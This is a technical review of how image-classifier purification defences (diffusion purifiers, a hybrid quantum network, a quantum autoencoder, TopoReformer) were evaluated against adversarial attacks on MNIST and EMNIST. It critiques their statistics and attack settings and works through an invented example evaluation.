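Kassis and colleagues argue mathematically that an attack with accurate gradients steers a diffusion purifier's denoising network into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. Jalal and colleagues had exploited the same weakness in Defense-GAN's generator. For both purifiers, the designers' own white-box attacks failed to follow the gradient through a long computation, and accuracy dropped sharply once others found better attacks.

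BPDA is a reasonable attack on a filter or a rounding step, but it is too weak against purifiers that generate a new image, such as Defense-GAN and diffusion purifiers. It assumes that the defence stays close to the identity function. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how purifiers respond to small changes in clean images and found that blurring and JPEG compression do stay close to it, while diffusion purifiers alter the image's structure much more.

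Digits are easy to defend because their pixels are nearly binary. In photographs, a purifier has to infer which of many intermediate values are genuine, so mistakes are more likely even without an attack. Purification can also weaken a classifier that is already robust. When Lee and Kim put a shortened diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained network, accuracy after PGD fell from 69.03% to 58.24%.

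With DiffPure, nearly half the images were still classified correctly under perturbations of up to 8/255, while with Defense-GAN almost none were under the strongest attack on it. The attack on Defense-GAN allowed much larger changes, so this comparison does not show that diffusion models are better purifiers.

Some evaluations on photographs are weak because stronger ones take too much computing time. Lee and Kim estimate that one PGD experiment through a purifier that calls its network 30 times takes almost ten days on a single A100 processor. Digit images are smaller and digit classifiers need far less computing, so the designer of a digit purifier can usually use exact gradients, many averaged runs and all 10,000 test images.

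## A hybrid quantum network on MNIST and EMNIST: 100% accuracy after the attack

Attacking digit images thoroughly takes little compute, but some evaluations on digits are still very small. In *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Strategies* (2024), Yocam, Rizi and colleagues tested adversarial training on a part-classical, part-quantum network. They judged the defence by the network's prediction accuracy after the attack, which was 100% in all six tests. However, the sizes of their datasets suggest that the network only had to tell zeros from ones, and each accuracy may come from just 64 images.

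### The network, the attacks and the retraining

A quantum circuit operates on qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In a trainable circuit, some operations rotate the qubits, and training adjusts the rotation angles the way it adjusts the weights of an ordinary network. Yocam and colleagues combined such a circuit with a small convolutional network. They simulated the circuit on ordinary hardware rather than running it on a quantum computer.

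The quantum circuit may contribute very little. In *Hybrid Neural Network Defense Framework*, the code page for a later dissertation, Yocam (ericyoc on GitHub) outlines a program that builds the circuit from its trained angles and the number of outputs, then averages the circuit's output with the classical network's. The image never enters the circuit in this outline, so the circuit adds the same constants to every image's scores. The 2024 paper describes the classical network's features as the circuit's input, so the earlier program may have been different. If it worked the same way, the experiment essentially tested an ordinary network.

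Yocam and colleagues applied white-box, targeted attacks in pairs: FGSM with C&W, FGSM with PGD, and C&W with PGD. In the later code, the second attack starts from the image the first produced. If FGSM and PGD each measure their budget ε from their own starting image, together they can change a pixel by up to 2ε.

The defence has four main steps:

1. Train the network on clean images for ten epochs, or passes through the data.
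2. Attack this network to produce adversarial images.
3. Mix these with the clean images and retrain the network on both.
4. Attack again and measure the accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues computed new attacks throughout training, whereas this procedure makes the training attacks once, against the network as it was before retraining.

### The results

The table gives all six results. The last column is calculated from the other three.

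| Dataset | Attack | Clean, undefended | After the attack, undefended | After the attack, retrained | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM + C&W | 100% | 16% | 100% | 1.00 |
| MNIST | FGSM + PGD | 100% | 5% | 100% | 1.00 |
| MNIST | C&W + PGD | 100% | 92% | 100% | 1.00 |
| EMNIST Digits | FGSM + C&W | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1.00 |
| EMNIST Digits | FGSM + PGD | 100% | 25% | 100% | 1.00 |
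| EMNIST Digits | C&W + PGD | 98% | 77% | 100% | 1.10 |

Yocam and colleagues also list the average loss for each test. On clean MNIST images, the undefended network's loss was 0.000641, 0.0029 and 0.00278 in the three rows. The clean loss does not depend on which attack comes later, so the rows must come from different training runs or different test images. On EMNIST, the highest clean loss is 74 times the lowest.

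### Probably only zeros and ones

Yocam and colleagues list 12,665 of MNIST's 60,000 training images and 2,115 of its 10,000 test images. For EMNIST Digits, they list 48,000 of 240,000 training images and 8,000 of 40,000 test images. They do not explain the reduction.

The standard MNIST files contain 5,923 zeros and 6,742 ones for training, and 980 zeros and 1,135 ones for testing. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MNIST* gives rounded figures of 6,000 training and 1,000 test images per digit. Cohen and colleagues balanced the classes in EMNIST Digits, so each digit has 24,000 training and 4,000 test images.

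| Images | Zeros | Ones | Sum | Listed in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, training | 5,923 | 6,742 | 12,665 | 12,665 |
| MNIST, test | 980 | 1,135 | 2,115 | 2,115 |
| EMNIST Digits, training | 24,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| EMNIST Digits, test | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

No other pair of MNIST digits gives either MNIST total, and any three digits together have too many images. The EMNIST totals are weaker evidence because any two digits would give the same totals, and so would a random fifth of the whole dataset.

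The conclusion that the network was given only zeros and ones is an inference. Yocam and colleagues state that their classifier recognises "[0,9]", which normally means all the digits from 0 to 9. It could also mean the two digits 0 and 9, but those would give 11,872 training images, which is not the number reported. The program may have been written for ten digits and then run on a filtered dataset. A random selection from all ten digits would be very unlikely to match both MNIST sums exactly.

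Using only some of the classes is legitimate if the researchers say so. *A novel Deep Learning approach for one-step Conformal Prediction approximation* (2022) calls its set of zeros and ones "MNIST2" and the full set "MNIST10", so readers can tell the two sets of results apart. *Reverse Derivative Ascent* (2021) also uses only zeros and ones, and acknowledges that this rules out a comparison with the best results on MNIST.

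### What two classes would mean for the accuracies

If the test contained only zeros and ones, a clean accuracy of 100% is unremarkable. A few pixels in the centre are enough to separate most of them, because a one has a stroke there and a zero is empty. The two digits are also easier to defend than most pairs. To make a zero look like a one, an attacker has to erase much of the ring and fill in the middle, whereas a 4 can become a 9 with one short stroke. The 100% after retraining might therefore be close to the true robust accuracy against small perturbations, but it would be weak evidence about a classifier for ten digits.

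The 5% accuracy under attack is also far below the 53.7% that a network would score on these zeros and ones by always answering "one". If the attacked network has only two possible answers, swapping them would raise its accuracy to 95%. With ten equally common digits, by contrast, guessing gives 10%, so 5% would suggest that the network had lost nearly all its information about the image.

The loss also suggests that the network was confidently wrong. Assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of 0.69 with two classes and 2.30 with ten. The loss in the 5% row was 7.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.04% for the correct digit.

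### Possibly only 64 images

The network processed images in batches of 64, and every accuracy in the results is a whole number of correct answers out of 64, written as a rounded percentage. For example, 3 out of 64 is 4.7%, 49 is 76.6% and 59 is 92.2%. The reported 12% would be 8 out of 64, if the program rounded 12.5% down, as Python does.

Yocam posted more MNIST results from 2024 on two GitHub pages, *Classical-Quantum (or Hybrid) Neural Network with Adversarial Training Defense* and *Hybrid Neural Network with Adversarial Defense Choices*. Together, the pages and the paper contain 16 different percentages below 100, all of which could come from a batch of 64. Only 64 of the 100 whole percentages from 0 to 99 are possible with a batch that size, so the chance that 16 picked at random would all be among them is less than one in a thousand.

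The likely explanation is that the program reported the accuracy of a single batch instead of the whole test set. Yocam and colleagues do not say this, and confirming it would require the original program.

### Recovering more than the attack removed

In the last EMNIST row, accuracy fell from 98% to 77% and rose to 100% after retraining. The recovered fraction is

(100 − 77) ÷ (98 − 77) = 23/21, or about 110%

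If the accuracies come from 64 images, the counts of correct predictions are 63, 49 and 64. The fraction is then 15/14, or 107%, which exceeds 100% by one image.

MagNet's recovered fractions exceeded 1 because rejections were counted as successes, but this network cannot reject an image. Here, the formula compares two different networks, the one before retraining (98%) and the one after it (100%). Retraining trains the network further on a larger set of images, so it can also correct errors that no attack caused.

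The losses suggest that this is what happened. In this row, the undefended network's clean loss was 0.0416, compared with 0.00164 and 0.000562 in the other two EMNIST rows, so it had probably learned less well from the start. After retraining, its loss on attacked images was only 0.00131, whereas in the other five rows this loss was higher than the original clean loss.

One could separate the effect of the attacked images from that of extra training by retraining a second copy of the network for as long on only clean images, then attacking both copies. Each copy's recovered fraction should also be calculated using that copy's own clean accuracy.

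Retraining can also make attacked images easier to classify than clean ones. The attacker uses the correct label or the target label to compute the change to each image, so with only two digits, most attacked images of 0 may receive one kind of change and most attacked images of 1 another. The network can learn to recognise the change instead of the digit. It then scores very well as long as the attacker keeps using the same method, like the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

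### An attack that 92% of images survived

On MNIST, the network still classified 92% of images correctly after the combined C&W and PGD attack with no defence. The defence could therefore add at most eight percentage points, or five images out of 64. A recovered fraction of 1.00 looks the same in this row as in the row with 5% undefended accuracy, where the defence had 95 points to recover.

In the further results on GitHub, the undefended network kept between 89% and 98% accuracy after this pair of attacks. A network trained on randomly resized images, one of the defences there, had 95% accuracy after the attack, compared with 98% for the undefended network and 100% on clean images. The recovered fraction is (95 − 98) ÷ (100 − 98), or −1.5, although the two networks differ by only three percentage points.

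Yocam and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small changes that C&W and PGD made, and they consider FGSM the most powerful of the three attacks. FGSM is usually the weakest of the three, and Athalye and colleagues list such failures of PGD and C&W among their warning signs.

Poor attack settings are a more likely cause than masked gradients, since FGSM evidently worked. The dissertation code runs C&W for only ten iterations, rather than thousands, and fixes the constant c at 0.1. If the 2024 experiment used similar settings, it stopped the C&W search far too early. FGSM may also have had a larger perturbation budget than PGD.

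### Three missing details

A reader needs three more details to interpret the 100%:

- **The perturbation budget.** Yocam and colleagues give none for any attack. The dissertation code uses ε = 0.03, but it also rescales the pixels by dividing them by 0.3081. If ε applies after this rescaling, it is only 0.009 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. PGD at ε = 0.05 left Hummel and colleagues' ten-digit network at 93.90%, so a drop to 5% on an easier task suggests a much larger budget or an unusually fragile network.
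- **The retrained network's clean accuracy.** Step 13 of the paper's detailed 16-step procedure measures it, but the results do not include it. The column headed "Clean Accuracy" is for the undefended network.
- **The network that the final attack targeted.** Step 14 applies the attack after retraining, which suggests new adversarial images computed against the retrained network. The results text instead describes the figure as coming from "attacked data" combined with a resistant model, which could mean that the researchers reused images made against the old network.

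The last of these matters most. If Yocam and colleagues reused the old images, the attack was pre-generated, and the 100% shows only that the retrained network correctly classifies images that fooled it before. If they recomputed the attack, the result is stronger but still covers only the attack method used in training.

Running a new attack on all 2,115 MNIST images would have taken a little over two minutes, based on the dissertation code page's estimate of four seconds per batch for a pair of attacks. Yocam and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks as future work, and Yocam, Rizi and colleagues (2026) repeat this in the book-chapter version of the paper. For adversarial training, a good start would be to attack the retrained network with PGD, using many steps, several restarts and a stated budget.

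### The rule of three

Even a test without a single error leaves some uncertainty about the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The resulting rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence:

| Images tested without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
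|---|---|
| 64 | 4.7% |
| 2,115 | 0.14% |
| 8,000 | 0.04% |

If the retrained network made no errors on the 2,115 MNIST images, its error rate is probably below 0.14%. But the published 100% is rounded, so the network could have made up to ten errors, and with ten the upper limit on its error rate is about 0.8%. If the test used only 64 images, the limit is more than thirty times 0.14%.

The limit applies only to new images from the same population, probably MNIST zeros and ones, attacked in the same way. It accounts for chance in the choice of test images, and a larger sample would reduce that uncertainty. However many images are tested with this attack, the results can't put an upper limit on the errors that a better attack would cause.

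### The same defence on ten digits

Yocam's dissertation, *Hybrid Neural Network Model Defenses* (2026), tested this type of network under 120 combinations of dataset, attack and defence. According to its code page, the digit tests used all ten classes, with 200 training and 50 test images per digit. Adversarial training achieved a recovery rate of 87% on a set of four traffic sign types but only 28% on EMNIST Digits. The code page defines the recovery rate the same way as the recovered fraction, so the 28% is probably comparable to the recovered fractions of 1.00 and 1.10 from 2024.

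Yocam attributes the low recovery to the variety of handwriting. That may be part of the reason, but the 2024 study used the same source of handwriting and reported complete recovery. The later study probably used ten digits instead of two, and the training set shrank from 48,000 clean images to 2,000. The attack settings may also have changed. These figures are not enough to separate the causes, but they show that the complete recovery reported in 2024 did not carry over to a harder version of the task.

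The harder task also revealed differences between defences, which a test cannot do when nearly every defence scores 100%. In the 2024 results on GitHub, four defences based on random changes to the images scored between 95% and 100% in all twelve tests, about the same as adversarial training. In the dissertation, adversarial training did 2.3 to 2.8 times as well as defences that alter the image at test time, including random resizing, cropping and rotation. Part of this gap may be due to how Yocam applied the random changes, since the earlier version also used them in training.

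### A quantum autoencoder that rejects images

Andrews, Sanjaya and Mishra describe their digit test much more fully in *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders* (2026). They used all ten MNIST digits, with 8,000 test images and another 2,000 for setting the rejection threshold. They also state the budgets and give clean accuracy with and without the defence. Their classifier is a simulated quantum circuit, and the version with 100 layers labelled only 81.23% of clean images correctly.

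The purifier, a quantum autoencoder, stores the 1,024 pixels of an enlarged image in ten qubits. Its encoder is trained to compress the image into fewer qubits and leave the others at zero. The defence discards these leftover qubits, replaces them with fresh zeros and runs the encoder backwards to reconstruct the image. Because the encoder was trained only on clean digits, adversarial changes should tend to end up in the discarded qubits.

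The full defence, QAE++, can also reject an image instead of labelling it. It adds two quantities: how close the leftover qubits were to zero, and half the gap between the classifier's two highest scores. If the sum is below a threshold, QAE++ rejects the image. Its accuracy counts both accepted correct labels and rejected wrong labels as successes. This is stricter than MagNet's rule, which credited every rejection of an attacked image.

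The table shows the results for FGSM on the 100-layer classifier. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| ε | Undefended | Autoencoder alone | QAE++ | Correct label given by QAE++ | Score for rejecting every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18.18% | 66.72% | 66.55% | 65.88% | 33.28% |
| 0.15 | 4.05% | 56.83% | 58.13% | 52.55% | 43.18% |
| 0.20 | 0.73% | 44.92% | 55.35% | 30.61% | 55.08% |
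| 0.25 | 0.11% | 31.05% | 66.91% | 13.85% | 68.95% |
| 0.30 | 0.01% | 21.82% | 78.06% | 6.18% | 78.18% |

From ε = 0.20 to 0.30, the QAE++ score rises by 23 points while the share of images that receive a correct label falls from 31% to 6%. At ε = 0.30, QAE++ rejected 7,003 of the 8,000 images, including 1,252 that the classifier had labelled correctly. A defence that rejected every image would have scored slightly higher. The recovered fraction is 0.96 using the QAE++ score, 0.27 using the autoencoder alone, and 0.08 counting only the correct labels that QAE++ gave.

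Andrews and colleagues report an improvement of up to 68% over a classical autoencoder. That figure is the gap between 76.35% accuracy with their quantum autoencoder and 8.51% with the classical one, on their 300-layer classifier at ε = 0.30. Only the quantum autoencoder could reject images. Without rejection, it scored 18.66%, about ten points above the classical one. On Fashion-MNIST, the classical autoencoder did better in many of the tests.

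The classical autoencoder follows the design in Khatun and Usman's *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations* (2025). Khatun and Usman trained theirs on attacked images, but Andrews and colleagues trained their copy only on clean ones, to compare the classical and quantum designs under the same conditions. The comparison therefore does not show whether the quantum version would beat the original defence.

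Andrews and colleagues appear to have generated the attacked images by running FGSM and PGD against the classifier alone, and to have added the purifier afterwards. They trained the encoder by gradient descent in a simulator, so an attacker with the same software could compute gradients through the purifier and classifier together. The attacker could also try to keep the leftover qubits close to zero to make rejection less likely.

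The published counts give a lower estimate of robustness even without a new attack. An attacker with a budget of 0.30 may also make smaller changes, and at ε = 0.20 the score was only 55.35%. QAE++ accepted the most wrong labels at ε = 0.15 (3,008 out of 8,000, compared with 503 at ε = 0.30), so an attacker who wants the system to act on a wrong label would do better with the smaller change.

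## TopoReformer on MNIST and EMNIST: one defence, six attacks

Yocam and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. TopoReformer, a November 2025 paper, tests its purifier on MNIST and EMNIST Letters against three adaptive attacks, as well as FGSM, PGD and C&W. On MNIST, the defended classifier had an F1 score of 97.62% after the mildest of these attacks and 15.65% after the most damaging. F1 is usually close to accuracy when a classifier does well but can differ from it when many answers are wrong.

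TopoReformer is intended for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text. Underline (2026), a site for conference talks, lists it in the January 2026 programme of AAAI, a large AI conference. An autoencoder first compresses an image into a short latent code, and a second network, the reformer, then redraws the image for the classifier. MagNet also redraws images with an autoencoder, but TopoReformer's autoencoder is additionally trained to preserve the topology of the data.

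### What the topological loss compares

Topology studies properties that survive stretching and bending, such as how many separate parts and loops a shape has. The training loss concerns how whole images lie relative to one another. It ignores the strokes within each image, so it does not directly protect the two loops of a handwritten 8.

Moor, Horn and colleagues introduced the loss in *Topological Autoencoders* (2019). They treat each image in a training batch as a point and link any two points whose distance is below a threshold. At a threshold of zero, every image is a separate part. As the threshold rises, parts merge until all the images are connected. The links that cause these mergers form the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points. A batch of 128 images has 8,128 pairs, but only 127 are in the tree.

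The latent codes of the same images have a tree of their own. For each pair in either tree, the loss compares the distance between the two images, d, with the distance between their codes, d′:

topological loss = ½ · (sum of (d − d′)² over pairs in the image tree) + ½ · (sum of (d − d′)² over pairs in the code tree)

Training minimises this, multiplied by a constant λ, together with the ordinary reconstruction error.

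Take three images, A, B and C:

| Pair | Distance between images | Distance between codes | In which tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 5 | both |
| B and C | 6 | 8 | images only |
| A and C | 9 | 4 | codes only |

The first half of the loss is ½ · (0² + 2²) = 2, and the second is ½ · (0² + 5²) = 12.5. Most of the loss comes from A and C, because the encoder placed these two very different images close together.

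The method can also track loops in the arrangement of the images. Moor and colleagues left loops out of their main experiments because tracking them only slowed training in early tests. *Topological Autoencoders++* (2025) describes a later version that tracks them.

The loss does not include the distance between an image and its attacked version, so it does not directly limit how far a small change to an image can move its latent code. If training makes the classifier harder to attack, it does so as a side effect.

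### One point of headroom

The table shows the MNIST results. The recovered fractions are based on a clean accuracy of 98%, which is approximately what the designers report for the defended classifier on unmodified digits.

| Attack | Undefended F1 | F1 with TopoReformer | Gain in points | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 96.62% | 97.62% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| C&W, weak | 30.41% | 65.86% | 35.5 | 0.52 |
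| C&W, strong | about 4% | 75.15% | 71 | 0.76 |
| EOT | 3.38% | 90.73% | 87.4 | 0.92 |
| EOT with BPDA | 3.21% | 64.71% | 61.5 | 0.65 |
| BPDA | 4.44% | 15.65% | 11.2 | 0.12 |

The recovered fractions for PGD and strong C&W are almost the same, at 72% and 76%, but accuracy rose by only one point for PGD and by 71 points for strong C&W. PGD had lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy only about 1.4 points below its clean accuracy. This gap is the headroom, the most a defence could recover without exceeding clean accuracy.

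When the gap between the clean and attacked scores is this small, the recovered fraction is very sensitive to rounding. If the true clean score were 97.5%, the fraction for PGD would be 114%, and at 98.5% it would be 53%. The same change moves the fraction for strong C&W by less than one percentage point. The calculation also mixes an approximate clean accuracy with F1 scores.

TopoReformer takes its FGSM and PGD attack strengths, along with its classifier's architecture, from Meng and Chen's 2017 paper on MagNet. At the same ε of 0.01, however, TopoReformer's undefended classifier scored almost 25 points higher than Meng and Chen's had under a similar attack.

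The small budget was reasonable for testing MagNet's detectors, but TopoReformer has no detectors and has to label every image. Changes that rarely fool the classifier give an evaluator very little evidence of how well a purifier repairs images.

The designers explain the small gains by saying that FGSM and PGD do not always succeed. That is true at ε = 0.01, but an evaluator can choose a larger perturbation budget. PGD reduced the accuracy of Hummel and colleagues' undefended network from 98.63% to 75.14% at ε = 0.10 and to 0.41% at ε = 0.30. Those budgets would have left a defence about 23 and 98 percentage points of accuracy to recover.

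Testing a range of budgets avoids having to pick one. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) tests FGSM and PGD on MNIST at ε from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01, so ε = 0.01 is only the weakest of 40 attack strengths. For C&W, which has no fixed budget, it reports the average L2 change instead of accuracy.

TopoReformer's C&W results show why this is preferable. The designers adjusted the attack until the undefended classifier did badly. The defended classifier then scored nine points higher under the strong version of the attack than under the weak one, although a stronger attack should not help the defence. The two scores may come from different versions of TopoReformer, since the designers tested several combinations of its parts. If they come from the same version, "strong" describes only the attack's effect on the undefended classifier.

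### EMNIST Letters

Clean accuracy on EMNIST Letters was about 94%. The table gives the F1 scores, with recovered fractions calculated from that figure.

| Attack | Undefended F1 | F1 with TopoReformer | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, weak | 36.54% | 69.66% | 0.58 |
| EOT | 1.42% | 73.28% | 0.78 |
| EOT with BPDA | 1.36% | 58.92% | 0.62 |
| BPDA | 2.03% | 12.77% | 0.12 |

The three adaptive attacks rank in the same order on EMNIST as on MNIST, so the surprising success of BPDA alone is unlikely to be specific to one dataset. Under EOT, the defended classifier scored 17 points lower on letters than on digits, although the clean accuracies differ by only about four points. The EOT result on digits is therefore a poor predictor of how the purifier handles other characters.

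Under the weak C&W attack, accuracy was higher on letters than on digits, both with and without the defence. The designers may have tuned the attack separately for each dataset, so this difference does not show that letters are easier to defend.

Some of the recovery may come from correcting errors that no attack caused. In one of the designers' examples, the classifier mislabelled an unmodified "i" with 0.38 confidence. After purification, it gave the right label with 0.51 confidence.

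### Why adding EOT weakened the attack

EOT averages gradients over a defence's random choices, and BPDA replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation. Adding EOT to BPDA should strengthen an attack on a random purifier and make no difference against a deterministic one. Against TopoReformer, it weakened the attack, raising the defended F1 score from 15.65% to 64.71% on MNIST and from 12.77% to 58.92% on letters.

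The designers suggest that the topological loss makes the purifier smooth on a large scale but does not control its behaviour close to each image, and that BPDA exploits the resulting local irregularities. But the combined attack also uses BPDA, so it should be able to exploit the same weakness. Also, BPDA usually treats the purifier as the identity function, in which case it ignores the purifier's local slopes.

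A more likely explanation is that the combined attack did not work properly. Such an attack usually lowers accuracy more than BPDA alone, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* when they attacked ME-Net, a purifier that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, PGD with BPDA left an accuracy of 35%. Averaging each gradient over 40 random deletions lowered it to 15%.

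Averaging can fail if the attacker does it only after the separate attacks have finished. The designers of Mixup Inference, another random defence, ran several attacks on each image and averaged the resulting changes, which left an accuracy of about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the defence's randomness in the attack and averaged over it at every step of PGD. This lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

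EOT can also weaken an attack by averaging over changes that the defence never makes. Researchers originally developed it to make images that stay adversarial after changes such as rotation. If TopoReformer's evaluation used random transformations like these, its EOT attacks had to fool the purifier across many altered versions of an image, which is harder than fooling it on one. An ordinary autoencoder processes images deterministically, so EOT may have had nothing useful to average.

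The undefended results make another possible cause, a larger budget for BPDA alone, unlikely. All three attacks should be identical on an undefended classifier, because it has no purifier to approximate and normally no randomness. On undefended letters, their success rates were 97.73% for EOT, 98.69% for the combination and 95.30% for BPDA alone. Hummel and colleagues repeated PGD from five random starts and saw accuracy vary by less than 0.2 points, so the settings of the three attacks probably differed somewhat. But BPDA alone, by far the strongest attack on defended letters, was the weakest of the three on undefended ones.

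One experiment could show whether the combined attack was poorly optimised:

1. Run BPDA with and without EOT on the same images, with the same budget, step size, number of steps and starting points.
2. Pass each finished image through the defended classifier 100 times, with fresh random choices if the defence makes any.
3. Compare the average loss for the two sets of images.

The combined attack tries to maximise the average loss. If the images from BPDA alone have a higher average loss, the combined attack missed better solutions within its own budget. If they have a lower average loss but cause more errors, the loss is a poor guide to errors and the attacker needs a different loss.

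Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the defence's random choices, which is an even easier check. Averaging then changes nothing, so the two attacks should return the same images, and any remaining difference suggests a programming error. To test the designers' explanation, one could retrain TopoReformer with λ = 0, which removes the topological loss. If BPDA alone still does much better than the combination, topology is not the cause.

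The result for EOT alone raises a similar doubt. Both of TopoReformer's networks should have usable gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking such a defence as a whole. If the EOT attack followed the purifier's real gradients, those gradients were far less useful than BPDA's rough substitute, which is a sign of gradient masking. Otherwise, the attack did not fully test the defence. The designers treat the high score under EOT as evidence against masking, but the 75-point gap between EOT and BPDA on MNIST suggests the opposite.

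### The strongest attack sets the estimate

An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so good results against the others do not compensate for a bad one. The three adaptive F1 scores on MNIST average 57%, but this average does not measure how the defence performs against an attacker who makes that choice. BPDA succeeded on 81.14% of digits and 84.46% of letters. If these rates cover all the test images, accuracy under BPDA was about 19% on digits and 16% on letters, and robust accuracy at those budgets can't be higher.

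The TopoReformer paper acknowledges that BPDA weakens the defence, but its conclusion calls the defence effective against adaptive attacks, citing EOT and the combination of BPDA and EOT but not BPDA alone. Hoang and colleagues are stricter, counting a purifier as effective only if it withstands both strong adaptive attacks and deterministic white-box attacks.

Running several adaptive attacks was still better practice than testing only with pre-generated images, and it exposed the weakness. But an attack designed for a particular defence can be weak against it. ME-Net's designers also built two attacks specifically for their defence, and both did much worse than PGD with BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that those two attacks were not the most appropriate ones.

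The 19% figure does not apply at ε = 0.01. The designers raised the strength of the adaptive attacks until the undefended classifier failed, which must have taken much larger changes to the images. Hummel and colleagues' network came close to failing completely under PGD only at ε = 0.20, so if the attacks on TopoReformer used an L∞ budget, it was probably about 0.20 or larger.

Combining the six attacks image by image requires the individual predictions. The published F1 scores are not enough, because each score summarises the predictions for many images.

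### F1, precision and attack success rate

Precision for a digit, say 7, is the share of images labelled "7" that really are 7s. Recall is the share of real 7s that get the label "7". F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Evaluators often calculate each measure for every class and then average the scores across classes. The invented results below are for 300 attacked images, 100 of each of three digits.

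| True digit | Labelled "1" | Labelled "7" | Labelled "8" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| 7 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| 8 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 18% | 40% | 25% |
| Average | | | | 44% | 20% | 18% |

Accuracy is 20%, so the attack success rate is 80%, but average precision is 44%. The classifier predicts "7" only 10 times, always correctly, so its precision for that digit is 100% even though it misclassifies 90 of the 100 images of 7s.

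TopoReformer's MNIST results under BPDA follow a similar pattern, with a success rate of 81.14%, an F1 score of 15.65% and a precision of 40.98%. The recovered fraction rises from 12% to 37% when it is calculated from precision instead of F1. On letters, precision was 35.42%, almost three times the F1 score. Under EOT, where most answers were right, F1 and precision differed by less than two points on both datasets.

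The success rates also need a stated denominator. For the undefended MNIST classifier under BPDA, the designers report a 99.60% success rate and an F1 score of 4.44%. If the success rate covered all images, accuracy would be 0.40%. F1 for a class is never more than twice its recall, and with classes of nearly equal size, average recall is close to accuracy, so the F1 score could be about 0.9% at most. The success rate may cover only images that were classified correctly before the attack, or the two figures may come from different runs.

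In the OCR tests, the defence looks more effective when judged by character accuracy than by attack success rate. The designers used FAWA, a targeted attack that disguises its changes as a watermark, and defended five OCR models with the topological autoencoder alone. For RARE, one of the models, the share of characters read correctly rose from 51.25% to 65.18%, but the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen text fell only from 99.92% to 87.67%. Without a defence, another model, Rosetta, read 69.66% of characters correctly even though the attack succeeded 99.83% of the time, because changing a few letters can be enough to turn one word into another.

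## A full evaluation worked through on a digit classifier

TopoReformer reports results for six attacks, but readers cannot combine its published scores image by image. A more complete evaluation of a digit purifier takes little extra computing. The example below uses an imagined purifier on MNIST, and all its counts are invented. The purifier reconstructs each image with an autoencoder trained on clean digits, then rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels. The classifier behind it is an ordinary convolutional network, left unchanged.

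Most of the steps come from two guides. One is the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which covers severe flaws, common pitfalls and checks for special cases. It helps evaluators find mistakes but cannot certify a result. Carlini and colleagues call all of its items, including the severe flaws, "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could pass every check, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not pass them all.

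Tramèr and colleagues describe how to design an attack for a particular defence. They studied thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all. The designers of most of these defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

### The threat model

The designers write down what the attacker may do before running any attack:

- The attacker wants any wrong label.
- No pixel may change by more than 0.2, and all pixels must stay between 0 and 1.
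- The attacker knows the code and parameters of the purifier and the classifier.
- There is no limit on computing time.

At ε = 0.2, PGD leaves an ordinary network with few correct answers, so a defence has plenty of accuracy to recover. The budget is also below 0.3, where people read about a fifth of deliberately altered digits as a different digit. The attacker's computing time is unlimited because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. The purifier makes no random choices, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image repeatedly.

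### Separating the data

The designers use 50,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images to train the two networks and the other 10,000 to choose settings, such as the number of grey levels. A random split would put the same people's handwriting in both groups, so the chosen settings could seem to work better than they would on new writers' digits. Yadav and Bottou's reconstructed dataset, QMNIST, identifies the writer of every digit, so the designers can keep each writer's digits in one group.

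The example uses 1,000 images drawn at random from the official test set and set aside until the settings are final. A real evaluation of such a small network should use all 10,000, but 1,000 makes the counts easier to read.

The evaluator can tune the attack on the test images, because any change within the budget that causes an error is an adversarial example, however it was found. Tuning the purifier on these images, though, would make it look better than it is. Athalye and colleagues liken a final adaptive attack to a final run on test data. If the designers then change the purifier, they need an attack adapted to the new version, and preferably new test images too.

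### Clean accuracy

The classifier labels 995 of the 1,000 clean images correctly without the purifier and 989 with it. The purifier causes eight new errors and corrects two old ones.

The loss on clean images can be much larger. *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier* (Kou, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested a defence that randomly replaces pixels with nearby ones and takes a majority vote over 100 altered copies. In one MNIST example, the defence restored the correct label for 24% of the attacked 8s but caused the network to mislabel 22% of the clean 8s. The clean 8s included only those the undefended network had labelled correctly, and the attacked 8s only those on which the attack had succeeded, so the 24% is a recovery rate, not an accuracy over the whole test set.

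### Designing the adaptive attack

The designers first run PGD against the classifier alone, which leaves 21 of the 1,000 images correctly labelled. When they pass the attacked images through the purifier, 962 are correct. Tramèr and colleagues consider such pre-generated attacks a useful sanity check but recommend putting the results in an appendix. For the main result, the designers attack the complete system:

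1. Read the code and identify every operation that could spoil the gradient. Here, only the rounding does.
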